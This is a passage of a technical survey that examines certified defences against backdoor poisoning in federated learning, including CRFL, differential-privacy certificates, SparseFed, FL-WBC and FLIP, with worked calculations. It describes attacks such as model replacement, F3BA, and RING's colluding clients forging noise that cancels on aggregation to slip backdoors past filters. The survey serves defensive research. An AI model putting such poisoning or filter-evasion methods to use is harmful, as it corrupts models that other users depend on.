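If the attack ends and every client trains honestly for the remaining rounds, the two runs apply the same procedure to different starting models. Applying the same procedure to two random quantities cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the divergence cannot grow, and the fresh noise makes it shrink.

Clipping leaves both models within ρ_t of the origin, and so at most 2ρ_t apart. Two Gaussian distributions that far apart still overlap. Their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, is

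2Φ(ρ_t/σ_t) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By a known result in information theory, a noisy procedure whose output distributions never differ by more than this amount multiplies the KL divergence by at most the same factor. The factor is always below one, and every clean round contributes another.

In theory, a certificate gets stronger the longer honest training continues after an attack, but whether the improvement is noticeable depends on the ratio of the clipping threshold to the noise. The table assumes that ρ stays at 3 and that 100 clean rounds follow the attack. Its last column gives the typical length of the whole noise vector for a logistic regression with 7,840 weights on MNIST's 28-by-28 images.

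| ρ/σ | Factor per clean round | Factor after 100 rounds | Growth of the certified radius | Typical length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9545 | 0.009 | 10.3 times | 133 |
| 3 | 0.9973 | 0.76 | 1.14 times | 89 |
| 4 | 0.99994 | 0.994 | 1.003 times | 66 |
| 300 | 1, to thousands of decimal places | 1 | none | 0.9 |

CRFL's default settings for MNIST (σ = 0.01 and ρ = 3 in the attack round) fall in the bottom row, where later clean rounds do not strengthen the certificate.

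Clean rounds would improve the certificate only if σ were around one, a hundred times the default. The noise vector would then be about thirty times as long as the longest model that clipping allows, and such a model probably could not learn anything. A backdoor may well fade during honest training, as it did in the model-replacement experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, but CRFL's proof cannot account for this at workable noise levels.

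### From a small divergence to a fixed vote

If the divergence between two distributions of models is at most D, the divergence between their vote shares is also at most D, because the same prediction procedure is applied to both. The attacker needs to turn label A's lead into at least a tie with label B, so the next step is to find the smallest divergence that allows this.

With p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1, the remaining labels share 0.2. The smallest divergence that produces a tie is 0.316, and it gives A and B about 0.363 each and the other labels 0.274. In general, the minimum is

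−ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)

and the prediction is certain to stay the same as long as D is smaller. The expression is zero when p_A = p_B and grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity.

A KL divergence of 0.316 corresponds to moving the parameters by about 0.79σ. Comparing the two Gaussian distributions directly would allow a move of 0.90σ, so using the KL divergence loses little. The KL divergence is useful because it provides a single measure for following the model from the attack round to the last round.

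### The certified radius

If all the malicious clients apply a change of the same size, the inequalities combine into a *certified radius*, the largest size of change for which the guarantee holds:

RAD = σ · √( −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) / (2mL²SP) )

S is the sum of (pᵢγᵢτᵢηᵢrᵢ)² over the malicious clients, and P is the product of the factors 2Φ(ρ_t/σ_t) − 1 over the rounds after the attack. The table lists the terms and their values for one MNIST image. The vote shares are invented, the 20 clients have equal weight, and the other settings are CRFL's defaults.

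| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p_A, p_B | Bounds on the vote shares of the leader and runner-up | 0.7, 0.1 |
| σ | Noise level in the attack round | 0.01 |
| m | Number of malicious clients | 1 |
| L | Limit on how fast the gradient changes with the data | √17 ≈ 4.12 (ρ = 3) |
| pᵢ | Client's weight in the average | 1/20 |
| γᵢ | Scale factor of the malicious update | 10 |
| τᵢ | Local training steps | 30 |
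| ηᵢ | Local learning rate | 0.001 |
| rᵢ | Share of altered examples in a batch | 5/100 |
| P | Effect of later clean rounds | 1 |

The product pᵢγᵢτᵢηᵢrᵢ is 0.05 × 10 × 30 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00075. Squaring it and multiplying by 2 × 17 gives 0.0000191. The logarithmic term is 0.316, and multiplying it by σ² gives 0.0000316. Dividing 0.0000316 by 0.0000191 and taking the square root gives a radius of about 1.29. If the malicious client changed its examples by less than this radius and otherwise behaved as listed, the prediction is the same as it would have been with unaltered examples.

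With m equally placed malicious clients, S contains m equal terms and the formula has another m in front of it, so the radius falls as 1/m. The other attack parameters act just as directly:

| Change from the example | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| None | 1.29 |
| 2 malicious clients | 0.64 |
| 4 malicious clients | 0.32 |
| Scale factor 100 instead of 10 | 0.13 |
| All of the client's examples altered instead of 5% | 0.06 |
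| Vote shares 0.5 and 0.3 instead of 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Noise σ = 0.02, same vote shares | 2.57 |

The last row is optimistic, since more noise usually makes the copies disagree more.

Adding clients increases the certified radius only if the attacker does not scale up its update to match. With 1,000 equally weighted clients and a scale factor of 10, the radius would be 64. But in model replacement, the attacker scales its update in proportion to the number of clients to cancel the averaging. Then pᵢγᵢ is 1 for any number of clients, and the radius is 0.64.

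The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, Hoeffding's inequality with α = 0.01 gives p_A = 0.952 and p_B = 0.048, so the radius in the example cannot exceed 2.1. For the same unanimous vote, the Clopper-Pearson method that FLCert uses would give p_A = 0.995 and p_B = 0.005, which raises the limit to 3.2 without more copies.

One can also fix the size of the change and calculate how many malicious clients the certificate tolerates. For a change of 0.3, the certificate in the example holds with four malicious clients but not five. Xie and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength, since their certificate relates the size of the trigger to the share of poisoned examples, the number of attackers and the length of training. Any comparison with FLCert requires this conversion, because FLCert's certificate gives only a number of clients.

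### What the malicious clients must not do

Cao and colleagues object that a malicious client may change its training data without limit, and the example supports this objection. The certificate tolerates a shift of about 0.008 in a parameter vector whose norm can be as large as 3, and the shift stays that small only if malicious clients limit their changes. If a malicious client submits an arbitrary update, only clipping limits the shift, and the model can still move from one side of the permitted ball to the other, a distance of 6, or about 750 times the tolerated shift. To certify the same vote against an arbitrary update in the final round, the server would have to raise σ from 0.01 to about 7.5, which is too much noise for the model to remain useful.

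The objection is decisive when the attacker controls the client's software, because such an attacker need not train on data at all. CRFL's guarantee makes more sense when the software is trustworthy and only the data are suspect, for example when someone has inserted altered records into a hospital's database. The scale factor would then be 1, and the radius in the example would rise to 12.9. If inputs are scaled to a length of at most one, that radius covers any change to the inputs in the altered 5%.

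Xie and colleagues derive L for examples whose inputs change while their labels stay the same, but the attackers in their experiments also relabel the poisoned examples, as one does when planting a backdoor. This gap looks repairable because, with inputs of length at most one, a new label changes the gradient on an example by at most √2, or about 1.41. The certificate in the original example, with a scale factor of 10, allows a gradient change of 5.3 per altered example (4.12 × 1.29). Setting aside 1.41 of that for the label would reduce the radius from 1.29 to 0.94.

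The formula also requires values that the server cannot observe, including the number of malicious clients, their scale factors, the share of examples they altered and how long they trained. The server can assume an upper limit for each, but the certificate fails if any limit is too low. FLCert needs only one such assumption, the value of m.

The theorem allows only one attack round, but a weaker guarantee could still hold under repeated attacks. At worst, the KL divergences from successive rounds add up, so with K equal attack rounds and no reduction in divergence from the clean rounds, the radius would fall as 1/√K. In the example, it would be 0.41 after ten attack rounds and 0.13 after a hundred. This calculation still assumes that the malicious clients stay within all the other limits in every round.

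In practice, the most important restriction is that the loss must be convex. Logistic regression meets this condition but neural networks do not, so the argument that two training runs stay close together fails for them. The value of L for logistic regression does not apply to them either. The theorem therefore does not cover the deep networks used for most image recognition and next-word prediction. FLCert's proof does not require convexity because it does not track the model's parameters.

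### How the radius behaves in experiments

Xie and colleagues calculated certificates for logistic regression on MNIST, EMNIST (which extends MNIST to handwritten letters), and LOAN (consumer loan records). They reported the share of test inputs that the smoothed model classified correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

More noise increased the largest certified radii but lowered accuracy at small radii. The formula multiplies by σ, but more noise also makes the copies' votes disagree more, which lowers p_A and makes some predictions wrong. An operator therefore has to choose between certifying many inputs at small radii and certifying fewer at large radii.

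The certified radii shrank as the number of attackers or the share of poisoned examples grew. The formula for the radius already contains both quantities, so these results add little beyond confirming that the vote shares did not offset their direct effect. They do not show whether real attacks succeed beyond the certified radius.

The CRFL paper also reports larger radii when a robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average. Such a rule gives outlying updates less weight, and a smaller pᵢ for the malicious clients raises the radius. However, the derivation above uses the same weights in both runs, whereas a robust rule calculates them from the updates. Poisoned data could therefore change the weights of honest clients as well, and a complete proof would have to bound that effect.

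### Attack studies that included CRFL

Two later studies tested CRFL on neural networks against backdoor attacks. In *Sniper Backdoor*, Abad, Paguada and colleagues (2022) consider a malicious server that sends a backdoored model to one chosen client and a clean model to the others. When they smoothed convolutional networks for MNIST and EMNIST with 1,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.01, the attack's success rate fell by less than one percentage point.

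This experiment tests smoothing alone. Abad and colleagues list a clipping threshold among their settings, but they explain that clipping needs an honest server, which their scenario excludes. CRFL's guarantee does not apply when the server is dishonest. The result is expected, because smoothing makes similar models give the same predictions. If the model that the client receives already contains a backdoor, small amounts of noise will leave the backdoor in most of the noisy copies.

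In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) tested CRFL with an honest server against F3BA, their own backdoor attack. They used 20 clients with non-IID data, four of them malicious, and drew participants at random each round. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a larger network, ResNet-18, on Tiny-ImageNet, a photograph dataset with more classes. With σ = 0.001, F3BA succeeded on nearly 100% of the triggered images. Two older attacks failed on Tiny-ImageNet at the same noise level.

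They then raised the noise until the calculated radius exceeded the trigger's size in every round. CRFL now stopped the attack in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy compared with plain FedAvg. Without an attack, FedAvg's accuracy was already modest, at 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and 37.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Neither result contradicts the theorem, because the tests do not meet its assumptions. The networks' loss is not convex, the malicious clients take part in many rounds, and they manipulate their updates as well as training on altered data. The theorem therefore does not certify the radius calculated in these tests, and the success at high noise is only experimental evidence.

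Fang and Chen also tested CRFL against a simpler attack without F3BA's special techniques, in which malicious clients just trained on triggered images. This is much closer to the attack that the theorem describes. After 50 rounds, the backdoor still worked on 87% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 51% on Tiny-ImageNet. Fang and Chen still recommend CRFL and Bulyan, a Byzantine-robust rule, to operators who can accept lower accuracy, because these were the most helpful of the seven defences they tested.

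## Can differential privacy certify a federated model against several malicious clients?

CRFL's guarantee fails once a malicious client sends an arbitrary update, because its proof assumes the attacker respects certain limits. Differential privacy instead limits the influence of every client, honest or not, in every round. It was designed to stop a published result from revealing much about any one contributor, but limiting a contributor's influence also limits the damage they can do. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to CRFL, uses this to derive certificates that allow arbitrary updates and do not need a convex loss. The certificates cover several malicious clients only when the privacy guarantee is strong, and they apply to an average over many training runs.

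### User-level privacy

Private training is random, so the same clients can produce different models on different runs. Let D and D′ be the data of two sets of clients that differ in one client. A training method M satisfies *user-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy* if, for every such pair and every set E of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

E could be the set of models that label a certain photograph as a bird. If δ is negligible and 10% of training runs without a particular client produce such a model, then at most 11.1% of runs with that client do so when ε = 0.1, and at most 27.2% when ε = 1. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

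Federated training obtains this guarantee by modifying FedAvg. In each round, the server picks s of the n clients at random. It clips any update longer than a threshold S to length S, sums the updates, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σS to each parameter of the sum. It then divides the noisy sum by s and adds the result to the global model.

Clipping prevents a malicious client from moving the model arbitrarily far with one large update. In the earlier one-parameter example, the malicious client sent −56.2 to move the parameter to −10. With S = 0.5, the server clips this update to −0.5, and the parameter before noise is 1.14, compared with 1.3 if all five clients had been honest. The noise then obscures the remaining difference. Random selection also helps because a client has no direct influence on a round in which it isn't selected.

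Each round reveals a little more about the clients, so ε grows with training. In one of Xie and colleagues' set-ups, the server picked 20 of 200 clients in each of three rounds. The total ε was 0.63 with σ = 1.8 and 6.93 with σ = 0.5.

The server has to be honest, because it clips the updates and adds the noise. It also has to see each client's update to clip it, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

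### Group privacy

The definition covers one client. To cover m malicious clients, change the clients one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. The factors e^ε multiply and the δ terms accumulate, which gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^(mε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ_m

with δ_m = δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((m−1)ε)) = δ(e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). This is *group privacy*. The exponential makes it expensive. At ε = 0.1, ten clients can multiply a probability by at most 2.7. At ε = 1 the factor is about 22,000, which is no limit at all unless the probability was already tiny.

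### Certified prediction

Xie and colleagues propose two criteria for robustness. The first, *certified prediction*, requires the predicted label to stay the same under attack. Each trained model gives every label a confidence between 0 and 1, and F_c is the average confidence in label c over all possible training runs on the honest clients' data. The scheme predicts the label with the highest average, denoted A, and the runner-up is denoted B.

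The privacy inequality concerns probabilities, but it carries over to these averages. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the probability that it exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and the inequality applies at each threshold. Write F′ for the averages after one client turns malicious. Then

F_A ≤ e^ε F′_A + δ and F′_B ≤ e^ε F_B + δ

The first inequality means that F′_A is at least (F_A − δ)/e^ε. Label A therefore stays ahead if this lower bound exceeds the upper bound on F′_B, and multiplying through by e^ε gives the theorem for one malicious client:

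F_A > e^(2ε) F_B + (1 + e^ε)δ

The factor e^(2ε) appears because the attacker can lower A and raise B at the same time. No other label can overtake A either, since they all start at or below F_B.

For m clients, group privacy replaces ε by mε and δ by δ_m. Solving for m shows that the prediction stays the same for every m below

K = (1/2ε) · ln[ (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

If δ is negligible, this reduces to K = ln(F_A/F_B)/(2ε). With confidences F_A = 0.9 and F_B = 0.05, the logarithm is 2.89. The certificate then covers one malicious client at ε = 1, where K is 1.45, and 14 at ε = 0.1, where K is 14.5.

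The exact formula gives almost the same answer when δ is one in a million, but Xie and colleagues use δ = 0.0029 in their tests with 200 clients, and then δ matters:

| ε | Clients certified, δ negligible | Clients certified, δ = 0.0029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 144 | 62 |

The certified number of malicious clients also depends on whether they join the honest clients or replace them. Xie and colleagues scale the noise to a change of S in the sum, which is the most that one client can cause by joining or leaving. A malicious client that replaces an honest one can change the sum by up to 2S, by sending the opposite of the honest update. Counting each replacement as one client leaving and another joining makes the proof valid for this case, but it halves the certified number, from 14 clients to 7 in the example.

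As with voting, the server can apply the theorem to the confidences it observes even if some clients are already malicious, because the definition of differential privacy is symmetric in D and D′.

### Why more privacy can certify fewer clients

In the table, ε falls while the confidences stay fixed. In practice, a smaller ε requires more noise, fewer rounds or less frequent participation, all of which tend to make the model worse. Xie and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The network's accuracy was 99.6% at ε = 1.85, 97.4% at ε = 0.63 and only 72.8% at ε = 0.28.

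A worse model is usually less confident in its predictions, so F_A and F_B move closer together. If F_A falls from 0.9 to 0.55 and F_B rises from 0.05 to 0.45 as ε drops from 1 to 0.1, the certificate still covers only one client, despite the tenfold stronger privacy. Too little noise also fails, because e^(2ε) grows quickly with ε. At ε = 3, certifying even one client requires F_B to be below 0.0025. The best setting lies in between, and the certified number of clients peaked at intermediate values of ε in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

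The formula applies however the training method reached its ε. A method that keeps the model more confident at the same ε certifies it against more malicious clients, and so does a more careful calculation that proves a smaller ε for the same training.

### An average over training runs

F_A and F_B are averages over all the random choices in training, including the noise and the selection of clients. No one can compute them exactly for a neural network, so Xie and colleagues estimated them by training 1,000 models for each setting and averaging the confidences.

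The estimate needs the same safety margin as CRFL's vote among 1,000 noisy copies. Even if every model gave label A full confidence, the theorem would therefore guarantee robustness to one malicious client only if ε were below 1.49.

The certificate applies to the average prediction of all the models that the randomized training could produce. A server that trains once deploys only one of these models, and the theorem does not guarantee that model's prediction, which may differ from the average even without an attack.

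A weaker guarantee holds for the single model. Suppose 5% of honest training runs would produce a model that mislabels an image. By group privacy, if δ is negligible, m malicious clients can raise that rate to at most e^(mε) times 5%, or about 20% for 14 clients at ε = 0.1. This bounds the probability of an error before training, but it does not show whether a particular trained model mislabels the image. FLCert-D's certificate is stronger in this respect because it applies to the actual models the server trained.

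Averaging many models also weakens the clients' privacy guarantee. If the server trains 70 models with ε = 0.145 each, the privacy budgets total about 10 under the standard rule of adding them. The robustness certificate can still use ε = 0.145 because it concerns the average outcome of a single run, but the clients no longer have privacy at that level.

### Bounding the attacker's success

The second criterion, *certified attack inefficacy*, does not ask whether one prediction changes. It assigns each model a cost C between 0 and some maximum C̄ that measures how far the attacker is from its goal. For a backdoor, this could be the model's loss on images that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. Let J be the average cost over training runs without an attack and J′ the average with m malicious clients. Xie and colleagues extend a bound that Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved for centralised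 training in 2019, and obtain

e^(−mε) J − δ_m e^(−mε) C̄ ≤ J′ ≤ e^(mε) J + δ_m C̄

where J′ also stays between 0 and C̄ by definition. The proof is the same as for the confidences, with C in place of the confidence. The left-hand side is the useful one for a defender, since it limits how low the attacker can push its cost. Ignoring δ, an attacker who wants to cut the cost by a factor τ needs at least ln(τ)/ε clients. Halving it takes at least seven clients at ε = 0.1 and may take only one at ε = 1.

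Suppose C is the share of triggered images on which the backdoor fails, and that share is 95% in a clean model. With five malicious clients, ε = 0.1 and negligible δ, the lower bound on J′ is 0.58, so the backdoor works on at most 42% of images on average. Applying the theorem's upper bound to the backdoor's success rate gives a much tighter limit. The success rate is 5% in the clean model and can grow by a factor of at most e^0.5, to 8.2%. Both limits are valid, so the defender can use the smaller one.

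This criterion covers a whole test set at once, so it suits attacks meant to ruin the model for everyone better than a separate certificate for each input does. For a fixed J, stronger privacy always improves the lower bound. But the cost measures only the attacker's goal, so a model that noise has made useless can still score well. For example, no client can influence a model that guesses between two labels at random, so in that sense it resists the backdoor perfectly. The bound therefore means little unless the operator also reports ordinary accuracy.

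Xie and colleagues found that the measured cost was close to the lower bound in tests with up to a few malicious clients. The gap widened as the number of malicious clients grew, so either stronger attacks or tighter proofs must exist for larger numbers of malicious clients.

### Poisoned examples and malicious clients

Many private systems offer *instance-level* differential privacy, in which D and D′ differ in one training example. Each client trains locally with DP-SGD, which clips the gradient of every example and adds noise. Since each example belongs to only one client, the system's ε is the largest of the clients' ε values.

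The same theorems hold for an example-level guarantee, but m counts poisoned examples rather than malicious clients. At ε = 0.1, the certificate from the worked example covers 14 altered examples, regardless of which clients hold them. A single client with 500 examples can poison far more than that. Group privacy could in principle cover all 500, but the factor would be e^50. A user-level guarantee instead covers everything a client does, whether it alters one example or all of them.

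Instance-level certificates also hold only if malicious clients follow the training procedure, because the clients add the noise. Xie and colleagues consider this realistic because phones often run a fixed program that the operator supplies. CRFL's guarantee depends on the same assumption.

Xie and colleagues proved a lower ε for Dopamine, an earlier instance-level system, without changing its training. Their calculation accounted for the server picking only some clients in each round. With 10 of 30 clients per round, the proven ε after 200 rounds fell from 2.70 to 0.87.

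### Tighter certificates from the whole privacy profile

A single pair (ε, δ) is a crude summary of a training method. Every method satisfies many such pairs, with a smaller δ for a larger ε, and the function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε is its *privacy profile*. Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, certify predictions from the whole profile. With p_A as a lower bound on the leading label's share of the vote and p_B as an upper bound on the runner-up's, the prediction cannot change if

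max over ε of e^(−ε)(p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the smallest share label A can have after the attack, and one minus the second is the largest share B can have. The profile δ(ε) is for the full attack, so it already accounts for every change the attacker may make. The maximum also covers negative values of ε. These use the fact, not used in Xie and colleagues' derivation, that privacy limits how much the total share of labels other than A can grow. In the example with 0.9 and 0.05, that share starts at 0.1 and can grow by a factor of at most e^(mε). Label A remains the prediction if 1 − 0.1e^(mε) exceeds 0.05e^(mε), which holds up to m = 18 at ε = 0.1, compared with m = 14 before.

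Using the exact noise distribution can certify even more clients. For example, suppose a single round without random client selection adds enough Gaussian noise to give ε = 0.1 at δ = 0.0029. Each malicious client then shifts the result by about 0.072 standard deviations. A certificate calculated directly from that shift covers 20 malicious clients, while the formula for K, which uses only ε and δ, covers 12.

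The profile also connects differential privacy to voting. Saxena and colleagues treat Deep Partition Aggregation as a random procedure that picks one partition's model and uses its label. The same idea applies to FLCert-D. If m malicious clients corrupt at most m of N models, a randomly picked model is corrupted with probability at most m/N, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = m/N. The condition becomes p_A − p_B > 2m/N. For the earlier vote of 420 to 50 among 500 models, it holds up to m = 184. This matches the FLCert-D certificate except for the tie-breaking rule.

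Because profiles combine easily, the method can also add noise to the test input and certify against malicious clients and changes to the input together. This joint certificate guarantees that an image with a trigger gets the same label as it would without one, as long as the trigger's total change to the pixels is small. FLCert's certificate does not guarantee this.

The experiments use centralised training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with individual records as the unit. The theorem would also work with clients as the unit, and clipping and noising client updates has the same mathematical form as DP-SGD, so the approach should carry over to user-level training. It would still need many trained models to estimate the vote. Saxena and colleagues also report an error in an earlier DP-SGD certificate by Liu and colleagues (2023), which did not account for how influence grows with the number of altered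 records.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) places this work in a line of research from Ma and colleagues through Xie and colleagues. Its framework, also for centralised training, randomises the data rather than the training algorithm. The defender can set separate limits on how many examples the attacker alters, how far it changes their features and labels, and how far it changes the test input.

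### A backdoor that hides in the noise

In *Your Privacy My Cloak* (June 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues seem to contradict all this by challenging the belief that differential privacy protects federated learning against backdoors. Their attack, RING, succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences that filter suspicious updates, at what they call a moderate privacy budget.

The RING attack exploits the noise that honest clients add to their updates. A malicious client stands out if it adds no noise, but adding genuine noise to become hard to detect weakens its backdoor. The malicious clients therefore agree on false noise that looks genuine in each update but cancels when the server adds the updates together, leaving the backdoor at full strength in the global model.

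These results don't contradict the theorems, because the attack falls outside what they cover in two ways. First, the system offers instance-level privacy, and the malicious clients replace the required noise with their own, which violates a condition of the instance-level theorem. Second, they poison far more examples than the certificate covers. In the paper's preliminary test of simpler attacks on MNIST, ε was 1, six of the 30 clients in each round were malicious, and half of each malicious client's data carried the trigger. If the 120 clients share the 60,000 training images equally, each malicious client poisons 250 images. At ε = 1, the certificate from the worked example covers only one.

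A user-level guarantee would prevent clients from tampering with the noise, because the server adds it after clipping. It would not necessarily stop an attack by six clients per round, since at ε = 1 the same confidences certify robustness against only one malicious client in the whole system.

The study does undermine the hope that privacy noise and filters for suspicious updates reinforce each other. Xie and colleagues suggest combining private training with robust aggregation and argue that the certificate would still hold, because processing a private result cannot make it less private. That argument applies only to steps taken after the noise is added. If the server filters the raw updates before adding noise, one malicious client may change which honest updates get through, and the sum can then change by more than the noise was meant to hide. If the filter comes after the noise, as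 in Li and colleagues' setting, the noise helps malicious updates pass the filter.

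## What do other schemes called provable or certified guarantee?

FLCert, CRFL and the certificates derived from differential privacy all give guarantees about predicted labels. Researchers also use "certified" and "provable" for theorems about the distance between two models, the loss on triggered images, or how often a set of labels contains the correct one. In *FedCert* (2024), "certified" refers to robustness against small changes to the test input, not against malicious clients.

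### Bounds on how far an attack moves the model

In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) limit how far an attack can move the trained model from the one that training would have produced without the attack. They argue that voting cannot protect systems with tens of thousands of clients, because a large random group will probably contain a malicious one. Their calculation assumes that each group contains 1% of all clients. With 10,000 clients, and so groups of 100, FLCert-P's inequality does fail once about 0.7% of clients are malicious, even if the vote is unanimous. With groups of ten the limit is 6.7%, so how strong the objection is depends on how many clients are needed to train a useful model.

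SparseFed trains one model on all the clients. In each round, the server clips the clients' updates to a maximum length S, averages them and adds the average to a memory vector. It then changes only the q parameters with the largest entries in that vector and keeps the other entries for later rounds. Malicious clients usually need to change different parameters from the honest majority. To have those parameters selected, they would have to send large values, which clipping prevents.

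The theorem allows an attack in every round. The attacker may change the averaged update by any vector whose absolute values sum to at most a. Let g_t be the gap between the attacked and the clean model after round t, again the sum of the absolute differences. The proof shows that

g_t ≤ (1 + λwc)·g_{t−1} + λ(a + 2b)

where λ is the server's learning rate, b limits the difference between the averaged update and the part that the server applies, and c limits how fast any entry of the honest update changes as the parameters change. The number w is 2q, because the two runs may change different sets of q parameters, or the total number of parameters if that is smaller.

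The first term, which lets an existing gap grow, is the reason for sparsification. Panda and colleagues calculate that c is 1/4 for a single-layer model with inputs between 0 and 1. For logistic regression on MNIST, with 7,840 weights and λ = 0.1, the gap could grow 197-fold in a round if the server changed every parameter. With q = 100 it can grow only sixfold. Even at that rate, the bound after ten rounds is about 1.2 million times (a + 2b).

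The published theorem replaces this round-by-round calculation with a single formula,

R = Λ(1 + wc)^Λ · (a + 2b)

where Λ is the sum of the learning rates. For the same ten rounds it gives only 51 times (a + 2b). The discrepancy comes from the last step of the proof, which needs (1 + wc)^λ to be at least 1 + λwc. This is true when λ is at least one and false for smaller learning rates, which are the usual ones. For some losses the gap really does grow as fast as the round-by-round bound allows, so the formula is wrong in such cases, and an operator should use the recursion. An algorithm in the paper's appendix calculates the radius round by round and avoids the faulty step.

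Panda and colleagues may also set a too low. They use the malicious share of the participants times S, but S limits the Euclidean length of an update, while the theorem uses the sum of absolute values. Converting between the two can multiply a by the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 89 in the MNIST example. With that correction and 2% of participants malicious, under their own limit on b, 2b is larger than a unless the q chosen entries hold more than 99.5% of the update's total.

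### From a distance to a label

In the experiments, SparseFed kept the attacked model closer to the clean one than other defences did, and the attack mostly failed. Each round had about 100 clients. On average two were malicious, and they sent identical updates to make the model mislabel 500 chosen images. The table gives the measured distance between the attacked and clean models and the share of those images on which the attack succeeded.

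| Defence | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: success | Fashion-MNIST: distance | Fashion-MNIST: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | 73,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 100% |
| Bulyan | 68,000 | 36.2% | 39,000 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 64,000 | 44.6% | 41,000 | 100% |
| SparseFed | 31,000 | 4.6% | 16,000 | 2.2% |

SparseFed has both the smallest distances and the lowest success rates, which Panda and colleagues take as confirmation of their theory. But their figures show only a loose connection between distance and attack success. On CIFAR-10, Bulyan's model ended up farther from the clean one than the trimmed mean's did, yet the attack succeeded less often against Bulyan. On Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), the attack succeeded completely at a distance of 39,000, while on CIFAR-10 it failed on most images at 64,000.

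As with Byzantine-robust aggregation, guaranteeing that an input keeps its label requires a second bound, on how much changing the parameters can change the model's output. This bound is easy to find for logistic regression with inputs between 0 and 1. The model gives each label a score and picks the highest, and changing the parameters by a total of R can narrow one label's lead over another by at most R. An input therefore keeps its label if that label leads every other by more than R. In a deep network, each later layer may enlarge the effect of a change in an early one, so the bound quickly becomes too large to use. Panda and colleagues claim only that models close to each other are "likely" to agree on a label.

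*CRFL* takes the second step by voting among noisy copies of the model. Panda and colleagues describe SparseFed as complementary to that kind of smoothing, and a server could combine the two. In the earlier example with vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, noise of standard deviation σ tolerated a move of 0.90σ, so tolerating a move of R would require σ to be larger than R. With R in the millions, that much noise would make any model useless.

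### Planted effects that fade

A poisoned model can stay poisoned long after the attack has stopped. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, explain this with the curvature of the honest clients' loss. Let δ be the difference that an attack has made to the parameters. After one honest training step with learning rate η, the difference is approximately

δ − ηHδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the client's loss. With one parameter, a curvature of 2 and η = 0.1, each step shrinks the difference by a fifth, and after ten steps about a tenth of it is left. With a curvature of zero it never shrinks. Attacks therefore last when they move the model in directions in which the honest loss is flat.

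Sun and colleagues checked this on Fashion-MNIST by measuring Hδ after ten attacks in one training run. It was 3.56 for the first attack, whose effect faded quickly, and at most 0.07 for the other nine, whose effects persisted. When the malicious clients steered their changes towards flat directions, the value for the first attack dropped to 1.06 and its effect lasted longer.

FL-WBC (the letters stand for "white blood cell") is a change to the honest clients' own training. After each step, a client finds the parameters whose gradients have barely changed since the step before and adds random noise to them. The accompanying theorem concerns a run in which the attack stops after some round, with effect δ₀. If δ_T is the effect T rounds later, then on average

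‖δ_T − δ₀‖² ≥ (Pτσ/s) · Σ η_t²Λ_t

where s clients take part in each round and each makes τ local steps, σ is the noise level, P is a constant from the assumption about curvature, and Λ_t is a lower limit on the squared size of the effect in round t. The sum runs over the rounds after the attack.

This is a lower bound on how far the effect moves, and the effect can move in a harmful direction. If it starts at 1 and moves by 2, it may end at −1 or at 3. The proof assumes that the noise removes the flat directions, and that changes in the effect are independent and average zero. Under the second assumption, the effect tends to grow. For example, an effect of 1 that moves up or down by 0.5 with equal probability has an average squared size of 1.25 afterwards. The defence works when changes point back towards zero and shrink the effect, but the assumption rules out such changes. The theorem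 therefore gives no upper limit on the remaining damage and does not guarantee a label.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Five of 100 clients were malicious, and in each attack round all five took part alongside five honest ones, trying to make the model mislabel one image. With the median or the trimmed mean, the model's confidence in the false label was still high ten rounds later. FL-WBC brought that confidence below 50% within one round when the clients had similar data and within five rounds when they did not, and it lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points.

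*LeadFL* (Zhu, Roos and Chen, 2023) also works on the Hessian from the client's side, but it adds a penalty term to the honest clients' training objective. It is designed for attacks that come in bursts, when many malicious clients happen to take part in the same round and overwhelm the server's filter. Combined with such filters, LeadFL often cut the backdoor's success rate from over 75% to under 10%. Its guarantee is a certified radius, so guaranteeing a label would again require a bound on the model's output.

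### Training against reconstructed triggers

*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) controls the loss on images that carry the attacker's trigger. Each honest client estimates the trigger by searching for the smallest pattern that makes the current global model assign its images to some other class. The client then stamps that pattern on its images and trains on them with their correct labels. A backdoor also works by making the model misclassify images that carry a small pattern, so this training counteracts it. At prediction time, the system also rejects inputs on which the model's confidence is below a threshold (0.3 or 0.4 in the tests).

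The proof covers logistic regression with one honest and one malicious client. Let v_t be the change that the defence makes to the score of label t on a given image. The first theorem bounds the change in the loss for a label y:

min v − v_y ≤ change in loss ≤ max v − v_y

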